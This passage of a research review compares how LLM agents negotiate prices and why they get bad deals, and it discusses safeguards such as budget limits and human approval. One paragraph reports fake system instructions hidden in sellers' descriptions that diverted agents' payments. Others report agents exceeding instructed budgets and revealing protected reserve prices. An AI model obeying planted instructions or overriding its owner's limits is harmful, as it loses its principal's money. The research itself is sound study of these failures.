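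How they divided that profit depended more on which company had made the model. When copies of the same model bargained, buyers averaged 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's most capable model kept only 27 percent when it sold to the leading models of the other two companies. Among OpenAI's models, capability helped a little. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 percent.

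The instructions affected the division more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from every round of delay. Those numbers explained 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's conditions produced.

### What the agents believed about each other

A more capable model may be better at arithmetic, following instructions or choosing an opening price, as well as at reasoning about its opponent. Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic, and Liang and Xu recorded offers and outcomes but didn't measure what the agents believed about each other, so their results can't show that the winners reasoned more deeply.

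Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did measure beliefs in *TERMS-Bench*. Thirteen models negotiated a price with a scripted opponent whose price limit, urgency and aggressiveness were hidden, and had to report their estimates of all three in every round. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Share of the available gain | Error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 0.271 |
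| Grok 4.20 | 60% | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 0.251 |

Gemini had the least accurate beliefs of the thirteen models, yet it got better deals than Grok, which had the most accurate. GPT-4o mini did worse than a program that moved 1 percent closer to its limit with every offer.

The researchers also gave some models the correct probabilities, calculated from the opponent's behaviour so far. This closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible strategy, and 18 percent for Grok, and it made GPT-4o mini slightly worse. GPT-4o mini hardly improved even when the researchers revealed the opponent's actual limit, urgency and attitude, so its main problem was acting on what it knew. The stronger models improved far more when given the same facts, so they seem to bargain badly mainly when they are unsure about their opponent.

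In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) used the same Qwen model for both sides of a car sale so that the two sides were equally capable. The agents negotiated ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. Some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and their written reasoning showed that they understood these priorities well.

Sellers averaged 0.45 when neither side had a list and 0.40 when only the seller had one, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The buyers' average rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The sellers' loss is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the list helped them. The sellers tended to offer buyers what the buyers wanted without getting anything comparable in return.

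In both experiments, the agents' beliefs were about what the opponent wanted. Neither experiment measured how deeply an agent thought its opponent reasoned, and the scripted opponent in *TERMS-Bench* didn't reason about the agent. A direct test would use the same model on both sides and change only how many steps each agent's workflow prescribes, as Mu and colleagues did with cooperating pairs.

### Simpler reasons for a bad deal

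Much of the price gap could come from the opening offer. In Anthropic's market, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents had bid. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. In the car sales, the opening offer also predicted the final price much better than either side's concern about price did.

Some agents give away information they were instructed to protect. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several models acting as sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early. Two models settled near that minimum of $225,000 whether they were buying or selling, while people settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. Zhu and colleagues saw buyers reveal their budget when sellers asked for it, and the sellers raised their price to match. Some buyers then paid more than the retail price.

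Other agents are too eager to agree. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model run a small shop, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. All thirteen models in *TERMS-Bench* got worse deals when the opponent's messages revealed its attitude. Friendly messages led them to concede too much, and pressure also made them bargain worse.

A buyer may also take the first offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants' and contractors' agents. The first offer won 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm, but an agent that doesn't wait for the others can't compare them. Speed helps sellers here because buyers don't compare offers, whereas in Brown and MacKay's model it helps because rivals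 anticipate the faster seller's reaction.

Weaker models were also easier to manipulate. Some of the businesses' descriptions included invented awards, false warnings about competitors or text disguised as system instructions. The fake instructions often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that obeys a fake instruction loses money regardless of which side can think further ahead.

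Calculation errors can be just as expensive. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them. To recognise a loss, they had to work out expected sales under uncertain demand. In four other cases, GPT-4o mini entered the price per unit where the total payment belonged.

### Price limits and human approval

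Telling an agent its limit is the simplest safeguard, but it isn't reliable. The buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* were instructed to reject any deal above their budget, yet Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent. The stronger o3 went over in 2.7 percent, compared with only 0.4 percent for GPT-4o mini, so a better bargainer doesn't necessarily follow instructions more reliably. Some sellers also accepted prices below their costs.

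Newer models seem to be better at walking away. In *TERMS-Bench*, thirteen models each faced 600 negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. Twelve made no deals, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one.

Software can enforce a limit even if the model ignores it. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weakest models, but they left such checks out of their experiment to see how the models behaved on their own. A correct check would block every contract with an expected loss, but it wouldn't detect a profitable contract that should have been better.

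A spending limit can also weaken an agent's bargaining. When Zhu and colleagues gave buying agents more money, the agents tended to accept any price within budget. The average discount fell by nearly 9 percentage points from the budget that led to the most bargaining to the one that led to the least. An owner could avoid this by setting the real limit in the payment system and giving the agent a lower target, though none of these experiments tested that.

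Google worked with more than 60 organisations to develop a payment protocol for agents, which uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases. Bansal and colleagues describe the protocol but didn't test whether it prevents losses.

Cosentino and colleagues tested a different remedy, requiring both agents to name something to concede and something to demand in return before every offer. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, this raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

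None of these experiments tested human approval. Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in important purchases. Anthropic let its agents close deals without approval but says real deployments shouldn't work that way. Approval might have stopped one agent from buying a snowboard identical to one its owner already had. It would probably have done less to prevent bad prices, because participants rated Haiku's deals as fair and would presumably have approved them. To catch a bad price, the person approving it would need a comparison, such as recent sales of similar goods.
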